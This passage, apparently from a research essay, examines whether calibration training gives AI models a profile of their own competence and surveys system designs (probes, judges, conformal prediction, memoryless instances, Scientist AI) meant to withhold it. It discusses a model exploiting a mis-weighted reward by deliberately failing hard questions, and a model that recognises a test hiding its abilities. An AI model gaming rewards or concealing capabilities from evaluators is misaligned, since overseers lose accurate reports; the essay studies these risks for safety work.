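p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Changing q has no effect on p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p, so the model minimizes its expected penalty by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. If p is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.5 and 0.30 for stating 1. Many natural-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and Y, its expected value would be 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for stating 1, so the model would do better by exaggerating its confidence.

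The Brier score alone would be a bad reward, because a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a perfect score. Adding Y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, solves this. A model that honestly reports its probability p of being right then has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model should give the answer most likely to be right.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested what happens when the balance between rewarding correctness and rewarding calibration is wrong. A small Qwen model trained on the Brier score alone got almost no answers right. When the reward includes correctness but doubles the Brier penalty, a deliberate mistake earns more expected reward than a real attempt whenever the chance of success is below one half. On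 one set of reading questions, a model trained with this reward got 53% of the easiest questions and 10% of the hardest right, compared with 63% and 21% for a model rewarded only for correctness. The model seems to have given up mainly where it was likely to fail, so the badly weighted reward for honesty had taught it to use its confidence to decide what to attempt.

Damani and colleagues used the correct balance to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty.

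| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on six other datasets | AUROC on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The Brier term barely reduced accuracy and made the model's confidence much better calibrated, even on unfamiliar questions. In a separate run on mathematics, it lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. But the error on other datasets was still large, at 0.21, and the model's confidences in contradictory answers to the same question sometimes added up to more than 100%.

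### How the reward favours a level and a profile

This reward doesn't directly score knowledge of general competence, but a model can earn more by using such knowledge. When it can't judge a particular answer, it does best to state its average accuracy, preferably for that kind of question, as in the earlier example of dates and causes.

Finlay and colleagues report that training apparently taught a model only a general level of confidence. They gave the model maths problems and rewarded it for the confidence it stated before reasoning. The table compares its calibration errors with those of an imaginary model that always states 80.5% confidence.

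| Test | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always said 80.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, as in training | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Graduate-level science | 61.4% | 0.190 | 0.191 |
| Trivia | 62.1% | 0.183 | 0.184 |
| Obscure facts | 4.9% | 0.756 | 0.756 |

The match is almost exact, and the model's AUROC was close to 0.5 on most of these tests. The model seems to have learned roughly how often it solves the training problems, then repeated that number even for questions it nearly always got wrong. That number would describe its competence at only one kind of task, and there is no sign that the model knew where it applied.

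Confidence stated after answering can have a similar problem. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with the reward that Damani and colleagues used. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. They attribute this to the model rarely stating a confidence below 0.5 before training. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model produces, so it does little to strengthen those that almost never appear.

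Their remedy is supervised fine-tuning beforehand on equal numbers of examples at every target confidence. Used alone, it cut the calibration error on unfamiliar datasets from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. The model became less overconfident but no better at spotting its mistakes, so much of the gain probably came from a general drop in confidence.

When reinforcement learning followed, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy across eight unfamiliar datasets was 0.73, compared with 0.51 without the extra round. Of these results, this one comes closest to testing whether training on single answers produces a profile. But the researchers, not the model, averaged the confidence, eight datasets are few, and the correlation could arise because some datasets are harder for all models.

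### Two models and two ways of asking

Steyvers and colleagues tested how far such training carries over, using GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B. They trained the models on exam questions (MMLU-Pro), school maths (GSM8K) and trivia (TriviaQA), then tested them on these subjects and on medicine, law and common misconceptions. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence. For each of the three training subjects, the model was trained on that subject alone. For the new subjects, it was trained on all three datasets.

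| Test questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Exam questions | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Trivia | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Medicine (new) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Law (new) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Misconceptions (new) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The fall from 0.75 to 0.04 in school maths partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions. In both the training and test sets, they left out many questions on which all ten answers agreed. This made the tests unusually hard for the model, so its usual confidence of about 0.9 was far too high. Stating lower numbers would have removed most of the error. The rise in AUROC is better evidence of learning, because lowering every number equally can't produce it.

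Calibration got worse on the misconceptions test, for which the researchers used the whole dataset. The model may have carried over low confidence from the hard training questions to a test it was better at.

The researchers also tested a second task, in which a model saw two questions and chose the one it was more likely to answer correctly. They trained separate copies to choose the question that had drawn more consistent answers. The copies improved at this task in both familiar and new subjects, but training on one task didn't reliably help with the other. In new subjects, the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence fell by 0.02 after training on comparisons, and its score on comparisons fell by 0.02 after training on stated confidence.

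Training on both tasks together improved stated confidence in new subjects for both models. Compared with training on comparisons alone, it raised GPT-4.1-mini's score on comparisons from 0.67 to 0.73 but lowered Llama's from 0.69 to 0.66.

These results suggest that the training is narrow. If a model used one estimate of its chance of answering each question correctly for both tasks, improving that estimate should have helped with both. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned two separate routines. Alternatively, the estimate may have improved, but the models may have learned to express it in only one format.

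We can learn little from either explanation about whether the models have a general picture of their own competence. Both questions in a test pair came from the same dataset, so a model could not choose between them by knowing that it was better at law than at medicine. The researchers also never asked the models to predict their score on a kind of task, or let them decide which kind to take on.

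### Models that describe what they have learned

Other experiments suggest that training can unintentionally teach a model about itself. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT models on scattered pieces of evidence and tested whether the models could state the fact that the evidence implied. In one task, the training examples gave only the distances between known cities and an unnamed "City 50337". When asked afterwards which city it was, GPT-3.5 named it correctly 56% of the time on average.

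Their coin task is closer to learning an error rate. Each training example showed the result of one flip of a named, biased coin, and the models were then asked how likely the coin was to land heads. Telling a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' answers were often wrong, but those trained on the 0.8 coin favoured 0.8 more than those trained on the 0.7 coin did. The researchers could use this difference alone to tell which coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight of GPT-4.

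Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risky choices or write insecure code, using examples that never described the behaviour. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained on risky choices would call itself "risk-seeking" when asked. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) found that GPT-4.1 models rated themselves as more harmful after training made them so, and as less harmful after further training reversed the change.

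Models can also report numbers learned this way. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two GPT-4o models on 5,000 choices, such as between flats, that followed random weights for features like ceiling height. The examples never stated these weights. The weights the models later reported correlated with those behind the models' own choices at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for untrained models.

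These reports may show less self-insight than they seem to. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training a model to take risks might also train it to call itself risk-seeking, without the model inspecting its own tendencies. What a model learns about itself can also be limited to one kind of behavior. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) produced accurate self-descriptions by adding a single pattern to a model's activations. But the pattern for risky choices had almost nothing in common with the one for insecure code, and using one in place of the other rarely worked. A model could learn several facts about itself in this way without having a general picture that lets it compare them.

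### Could confidence targets teach an error rate?

A set of confidence targets contains more than enough information to teach a model its general level of competence. Suppose a developer trains a model on 2,000 targets with a standard deviation of 0.3. Their average has a standard error of 0.3/√2,000, or about 0.007. If the questions are split evenly among 14 subjects, as many as MMLU-Pro covers, the average for each subject has a standard error of about 0.025, which would give a fairly precise profile of the model's competence. Each target is also more informative than a single right-or-wrong result, because it is an estimate of a probability.

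Extracting the profile would be harder than extracting the bias of a coin because questions don't come labelled by topic. Every flip came with the coin's name, but nothing marks a question about the Treaty of Tordesillas as "Iberian history". When Treutlein and colleagues trained models on a mixture of unnamed functions, the models identified them better than chance but poorly overall. Reinforcement learning adds another obstacle because it makes the number a model produces more or less likely without providing a target.

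Errors are also harder to recognise than risk-taking. A risky choice is recognisably risky, but the answer "1495" doesn't look any more wrong than "1494". The model can learn its error rate only from the training targets or rewards, so calibration training supplies information that ordinary examples of its answers would lack.

### Three ways to keep competence out

A developer who wanted honest confidence without a competence model might train only after-the-fact confidence. Much existing work already does this. Hathidara notes that earlier reinforcement-learning methods train confidence in a single output, not in an agent's eventual success on a long task. Confidence trained this way can still be useful. When Finlay and colleagues trained their larger model on after-the-fact confidence alone, its confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.81 on both maths and trivia.

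Finlay and colleagues suggest that training in-advance confidence encourages a model to explicitly estimate whether it can solve a problem, perhaps from cues such as subject and format. They haven't tested this directly. If they are right, leaving out in-advance confidence would remove one route to a competence model. The developer should then also use the result of each answer as the target, because a success rate over many attempts describes the question rather than the particular answer. But the reward would still favour a built-in level or profile whenever an answer gave few clues to its own correctness. These experiments don't show whether after-the-fact training also improves a model's forecasts.

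Another precaution is to leave questions about the model's abilities out of the training. This is close to existing practice, since the confidence examples that Steyvers and colleagues used contain none. It is unlikely to be enough, because the models that Betley and colleagues trained could describe themselves without any practice in doing so. It might still make self-descriptions less accurate, since practice seems to improve them. When Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report some of their preferences, the correlation between reported and actual preferences rose to about 0.75 for the preferences left out of that training.

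The most drastic proposal is to remove text about AI systems from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this for a different purpose in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and used a list of terms that flagged 9.3% of the data as text about AI. In invented scenarios, the model trained on filtered text chose the harmful option 31% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on unfiltered text. Adding stories about well-behaved AI systems to unfiltered text lowered the rate further, to 9%.

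Tice and colleagues measured the models' behavior but not their knowledge of their own abilities. Filtering could plausibly remove general claims such as "language models are bad at counting". It would keep all the ordinary text that shows which questions people find hard, and it would not affect any information about the model's errors that calibration training adds later. The filtered model also kept basic knowledge about AI.

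### The missing experiment

A direct test would train a model only on confidence in single answers, then ask it about kinds of task that the training left out. It would also need to control for difficulty that all models share. *Looking Inward* (2024) provides a precedent, in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data.

Suppose model A gets 70% of the training questions right and model B gets 50%, and the two have different strengths. The researchers make four copies of A.

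| Copy of A | Training |
|---|---|
| Own answers | States its confidence in A's answers, with a Brier penalty after each |
| Other's answers | The same, using B's answers and results |
| Direct | Predicts A's accuracy on whole kinds of task |
| Untrained | None |

The training should adjust only the stated confidence, so that the copy trained on B's answers doesn't start answering like B. It shouldn't include estimates made in advance or questions about ability. Afterwards, the researchers measure each copy's accuracy again, in case the training has changed it.

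To test the level, the researchers describe a new kind of task and ask each copy how many of 100 questions it would get right. If training on single answers teaches a level, the first copy's predictions should move towards A's accuracy and the second copy's towards B's. To test the profile, they compare predictions across many new kinds of task after removing the difficulty that all models share, as Kim and Moon did. The first copy should then do better than the second. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 80% power would take about 85 kinds of task with one model, or fewer if they repeated the experiment with several models.

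A copy might make accurate predictions without using them, so the researchers should also let each copy choose which kinds of task to attempt for points before it sees any questions. If the first copy improved on none of these tests but the direct copy had learned its general level of competence, the tests could evidently detect such learning. The first copy's failure would then be evidence that training on single answers doesn't teach it.

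Training for honest confidence will most likely teach a model how accurate it is overall, but not how its accuracy varies across tasks, because even Kim and Moon's models, which were trained directly on their own accuracy, learned little more than their overall accuracy.

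## Which system designs could supply confidence while withholding a competence model?

If training can't reliably keep confidence in single answers separate from a general model of competence, a developer could try to separate them in the design of the whole system. A system could estimate its competence by averaging its confidences, but it would need representative questions, a running total, access to the confidences, labels for kinds of task, and a way to tell which answers are its own. Most of the six designs below remove at least one of these, but each leaves ways for the system to regain the information.

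Suppose a hospital runs a system that answers doctors' questions and gets 88% of cardiology questions and 62% of dermatology questions right. The hospital wants an accurate confidence estimate with every answer, but it doesn't want the system to have those two percentages available when it decides what to do.

### Confidence added outside the model

The simplest design leaves the model unchanged and calculates confidence in a separate program, which shows the number only to the doctor. The program might be a probe on the model's activations or a fitted correction such as temperature scaling. The model has no access to the confidences, so it can't average them.

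Such a probe can work before the model has written anything. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded activations just after a model read a question and trained probes to predict whether its answer would be right. Probes trained on trivia also worked on other sets of factual questions and predicted correctness better than the confidence the models stated in advance, but they were weaker on school maths. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes directly on marked attempts at maths problems and got better results there, with an AUROC of up to 0.85.

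The hospital would need access to the model's activations, which companies that rent out their models usually keep private. It would also need some answers marked right or wrong, though perhaps not many. Xiao and colleagues took a program trained to predict correctness on one set of questions and corrected its confidences using marks for 5% of a new set. The corrected program was about as well calibrated as one trained on the new set.

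The main weakness is that hiding the probe's output leaves the information it reads in the model. Kumaran and colleagues' experiments suggested that a model stores its own estimate just after answering. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that when models reply "I don't know", the probe's score for the question is usually low, so their behaviour already follows a similar signal. LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit in Montreal, reports that models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can tell when researchers disturb their activations and identify the affected sentence, often perfectly. Noticing a disturbance is much easier than reading one's own confidence, but the result makes it risky to assume that a model can't use its internal state.

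### A second model as judge

The hospital could instead have a different model judge each answer. This loses little accuracy, because other models predict a model's correctness about as well as the model itself does. Xiao and colleagues' judge, trained on the records of eight models, had an AUROC of 0.89 for answers by Llama-3.1-8B on the MMLU exam and 0.87 for answers by Gemma-3-27B. Its calibration errors were about 0.02 and 0.03, respectively. It did equally well when the models wrote database queries.

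The answering model produces no confidence in this design, but the judge may contain a model of its competence. Xiao and colleagues gave the judge the identity of the model that wrote each answer, so that it could learn each model's record. A judge like this could contain a profile of the hospital's system. That matters little while the judge only scores answers, but if the answering model could call the judge as a tool, it could get at the profile by submitting sample questions from each field and comparing the scores. A developer who used the judge's scores as training rewards would also give the answering model a form of calibration training.

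A capable model could benefit from a leaked record even without training. Xiao and colleagues added five similar past questions to the judge's prompt, each with the answer given and whether it was right. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, this raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.86 for Llama's answers and from 0.73 to 0.80 for Gemma's. A smaller judge didn't benefit. The records described other models, but a model could use its own record in the same way.

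A judge also has to run on every answer and have knowledge of the subject. A hospital that already uses the most capable model available may not be able to find a judge with more knowledge of it.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. To use it, the hospital collects 19 multiple-choice questions with known answers. It then scores each question as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right option.

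The hospital then chooses an acceptable error rate α, say 10%, and sorts the 19 scores from lowest to highest. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard rule for choosing which score to use as the threshold:

rank = (number of marked questions + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Here the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th score is 0.85, the system shows every option with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives the four possible diagnoses for a new patient probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, the doctor sees the first two.

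The guarantee is

P(the right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The rule assumes that the new question and the 19 marked ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 is equally likely. The new question's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18. The model doesn't have to be calibrated. With fewer than nine marked questions, the rule requires a higher rank than there are scores, so the system has to show every option.

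*Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) warns against removing the marked questions that the model got wrong, because the remaining questions would no longer be exchangeable with new ones. The hospital's threshold would then be too strict, and the sets would miss the right answer too often.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If doctors ask equally often about both fields, the sets could include the right answer for 97% of cardiology questions and 83% of dermatology questions and still meet the 90% target. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction* shows this problem with questions about inventions and landmarks. The ordinary method met its target for the two categories together, but only the paper's adaptive method came close within each one. The hospital could set a separate threshold for each field, much as *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* does for each class of answer. The thresholds would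 show roughly where the model is weaker, but only the hospital would have them.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) explains that free-text answers are harder because a right answer can be worded in many ways, so nobody can list and score all the options. Choosing from several model-written answers doesn't fully solve this. If the right answer appears among them for only 80% of the marked questions, no threshold can guarantee 90%.

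Alternatively, a system can show one answer or none. Suppose doctors ask 100 questions, and the system answers 20 of them and gets 8 wrong. Only 8% of the questions led to a wrong answer, but 40% of the answers that doctors saw were wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) therefore aims to control the error rate among the answers shown. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also uses held-out questions to choose its threshold, but it claims no conformal guarantee, including when the kind of question changes, as it would if a hospital started asking about a new disease.

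Conformal prediction keeps its threshold outside the model, so it blocks access like a probe does. The model can regain the information if it sees what the system did with its answers. For example, if the conversation shows that the software withheld half the model's dermatology answers and a tenth of its cardiology answers, the model has a record of where it does badly. The method also doesn't give the doctor confidence in a single answer, because the 90% describes the procedure over many questions, and some sets are much more reliable than others.

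### No memory between questions

The hospital could also start every question with a blank context. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as using a "fresh instance" for each query, so that identical queries get identical results. Nothing carries over from one answer to the next, so the model can't keep a running total. This is easy to set up and works with any model.

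Clearing a model's memory between queries doesn't erase what it learned in training, including any earlier estimate of its abilities. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a hidden agent inside a system might work out its situation from the wording of a query, and they recommend leaving the system itself out of the question where possible. A long query can partly replace memory, too. If a doctor submits 100 questions together, the model can compare its confidence across them before the software clears anything.

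This design mainly inconveniences users. A doctor can't ask, "What if the same patient also has a fever?" without describing the patient again. If the software adds the earlier conversation for her, the design loses much of its effect. The system also can't learn from a correction, so it may repeat a mistake that the doctor pointed out an hour earlier.

### A table that only the operator sees

People can also keep the competence model themselves. The hospital marks a sample of answers, records 88% accuracy for cardiology and 62% for dermatology, and uses a separate program to send dermatology questions to a specialist. The AI model never gets the labels or the totals. Wang found that a program of this kind reduced confident failures far more than giving models their own scores did.

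The program can also make a separate estimate for each question. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of several models and sent every maths problem to the model that offered the best balance of expected success and cost. On one collection of competition problems, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. They found that the quality of the estimates affected results more than the rule for using them did.

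A table by field is simpler but cruder. A rash caused by a heart drug belongs to both cardiology and dermatology, and some dermatology questions are easy. The hospital also has to keep marking answers, because the table goes out of date whenever the model or the questions change.

Information about the model's competence would probably leak most often through its instructions. A model instructed to "refer all skin conditions to a dermatologist" learns which field people think it is weak in. Even without this instruction, a model could work out the weak field if it can see the log of referrals.

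### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others for a system that makes predictions but has no goals. LawZero, where Bengio is scientific director, is developing it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a central part, called the Predictor, that receives a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and answers with its confidence that the statement is true, given as a probability such as 0.05.

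The 2025 version has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what, and gives more weight to those that are short and explain the data well. An inference machine then averages over the theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Bengio and colleagues describe the system as having no persistent goals and "no built-in situational awareness", meaning no awareness of its own place in the world.

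*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines the Predictor more formally. Its output depends only on the current query, and it has no memory that it can write to and read later. Its training must also be "consequence-invariant", which rules out rewarding it for its answers' effects on the world. Ordinary program code that people can inspect surrounds the Predictor and handles any actions.

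The Predictor can still have some information about its own reliability, and the 2025 plan includes training it to learn how far to trust its outputs. It would add a second layer of per-answer confidence by putting a range around each probability, to allow for errors caused by limited computing power. It would apply stricter safety limits where the range was wide.

In the 2026 version, the Predictor also has to forecast the effects of its own answers. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding code asks how likely some specified harm is if it releases the answer and if it doesn't, and compares the two:

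added risk = logit P(harm if released) − logit P(harm if withheld)

The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). If releasing an answer about a toxin would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 3%, the added risk, measured as the increase in the logit, is about 1.1. The code withholds the answer if the added risk reaches a set threshold. It can give the Predictor a history of earlier queries to use in this forecast.

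A system could also regain a competence estimate through its training data. Bengio and colleagues forbid using the results of an answer in the current training run, but allow developers to record them as ordinary observations for a later one. A later Predictor could then learn how often its predecessor was right about skin diseases. "The Predictor gets at least 60% of dermatology questions right" is also a statement about the world, so a good Predictor should be able to give it a sensible probability. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, suggest that the public shouldn't be able to ask about the behaviour of agents. But the Predictor isn't supposed to be an agent, so this rule might not cover questions about its accuracy.

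The Predictor still wouldn't have a competence model in the strict sense, because the surrounding code chooses what to do. If that code queried the Predictor about how well it would do at various tasks, stored the outputs and used them to choose, the system as a whole would have a competence model. People could at least read the code that made the choices.

The case for the design's safety doesn't depend on withholding one. The main theorem in the 2026 paper limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

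P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised Predictors are sorted into groups with similar training error, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies would have to misjudge 100 crucial replies for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent probability of 1 in 100, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They point out that real errors needn't be independent, so the figure is only an illustration. They argue that C is small because training doesn't reward the harm. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured R or C, and neither is defined in terms of what the Predictor knows about its abilities.

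This design would also take the most resources to build. The 2026 paper calls for training the Predictor from scratch on text converted to separate established facts from claims that somebody made. It specifies what the conversion must achieve but doesn't give a finished method, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agents built on top of the Predictor as a direction of current research, but the safety argument doesn't cover them.

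### How the hospital's system could relearn its strengths

Suppose the hospital combines three of these designs. A probe shows confidence only to the doctor, the model starts every question with a blank context, and the hospital keeps the table and uses it to send questions elsewhere. On the first day, a doctor asks about an irregular heartbeat and sees an answer marked 91% confident. She then asks about a rash, and the software refers her to a dermatologist. The model has received only the heartbeat question and no numbers. The table below shows how each design could fail in later use.

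| Source of the leak | Probe shown only to the doctor | No memory | Table kept by the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The doctor pastes in earlier scores | The software adds earlier exchanges to the question | The history shows which questions went elsewhere |
| Published test scores | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Training on the system's logs | The logs contain the scores | Training preserves what the software cleared | The logs contain the referrals |

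A few past scores are enough to reveal the difference between the fields. Suppose the hospital turns off referrals for a week, and a doctor pastes in six cardiology scores and six dermatology scores and asks why they vary. If scores within a field have a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.12. The true difference is 0.26, so it would usually show up. If the doctor pasted in only whether each answer was right, the doctor would need about 26 answers from each field to show the difference as clearly.

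Published scores are harder to keep out because other people publish them. The hospital could block web searches and avoid telling the model its name, so that it couldn't tell which scores were its own. But a model that had read only about its competitors could still learn which fields are hard and form a fairly good profile of itself, because most of that difficulty is shared across models, as Kim and Moon's visual tests showed. It might not use that profile, since Wang's models didn't act on their own scores when the prompt merely stated them.

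Training on logs is probably the most serious leak, because it puts the information into the model permanently. Kim and Moon's models learned their overall level of competence well from their own graded results. The hospital should therefore remove scores, corrections and referrals from its logs before training on them. It would lose some useful data, because a doctor's correction teaches the model the right answer as well as that the model was wrong.

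### How to test whether the separation worked

An AI system's statement that it has no idea how good it is at dermatology is weak evidence that it lacks a competence model. Training may have produced the statement, and the system's choices may depend on information that it doesn't report. A convincing test would also examine its choices and internal computation.

To test choices, researchers could repeatedly offer the model ten unseen questions from whichever of two fields it picks, with a point for each right answer. If the model picks cardiology, the choice may reflect only that cardiology is easier for every model. Researchers therefore need pairs of fields in which this model does better in the field where most models do worse. They would need about 200 offers to reliably distinguish a model that picks its better field 60% of the time from one that picks at random. They should repeat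 the test with a long conversation history, with web search, and after every round of training, because a design that passes with a blank context may fail in ordinary use.

Researchers can check for memory more simply by asking a question, running 50 others, and then asking the first one again with the same settings for random choices. If the output changes, something from the earlier questions may have carried over.

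Internal tests should compare the information in a model with what the model can report. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) shows one way to do this. The researchers altered a model's activations at one of nine sentences, then tried to identify the sentence both with a probe trained on the model's activations at the end of the prompt and from the model's own answer at the same point. The same comparison could show whether a model contains a profile that it can't state. To find out whether the model uses the profile, researchers would then have to alter it and see whether the model's choices of field changed.

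Probes can also learn something other than what they are meant to measure. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe trained to predict which multiple-choice option a model would choose. On 155 questions that the model answered wrongly, the probe predicted the correct option 70% of the time and the model's actual choice only 17% of the time. The model was usually right, so the probe could have done well in training by learning to recognise correct options. Similarly, a probe trained to measure a model's competence might instead be measuring how hard the questions are in general. Researchers can check for this by testing whether the probe predicts other models' accuracy equally well.

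If all these tests find nothing, the separation may have worked, or the tests may have been too weak, as Kim and Moon's small probing experiment may have been. A model that recognised the test might also pick fields at random to hide information about its competence, which is a reason to look for the signal inside the model as well.

### Are these designs practical for agents?

These designs work better for a system that answers questions than for an agent that works for days. An agent has to decide which steps to attempt before it attempts them, and it can't use a confidence that only the user sees. It also needs memory to do a long job, and its notes on failed steps will gradually show where it is weak. On this view, designers can't withhold a competence model from an agent for long without severely limiting what it can do.

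The best reply is that a separate program could supply the estimate. Before each step, it could read the agent's activations, estimate the agent's chance of success, and either let it continue or send the step to somebody else. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes show that this is possible for single problems, but it may be harder for agents. When they let the model gpt-oss-20b reason for longer, its accuracy on maths rose from 87% to 92%, while the AUROC of a simple probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more complex probe reached 0.76, so the information was still present but harder to extract. Agents usually reason at length, and a step in a long project depends on more than the text of one question.

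An agent can also learn about its competence from decisions made outside it. If the program takes away 40% of the agent's dermatology tasks and 10% of its cardiology tasks, the agent would need only about 20 tasks in each field to notice the difference. The program could prevent this by returning finished work without indicating who did it, but then the agent couldn't plan around its limits the way Basich and colleagues' delivery robot did.

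A separate planner could solve this by making the whole plan and giving the agent only the steps it is likely to complete. The planner would need a profile of the agent, so the competence model would still exist, but in a part of the system that might be easier to inspect. This design would be safer if the planner were readable code working from a table. If the planner were another capable AI system with unknown aims, it could use the profile to choose harmful tasks that the agent was likely to complete.
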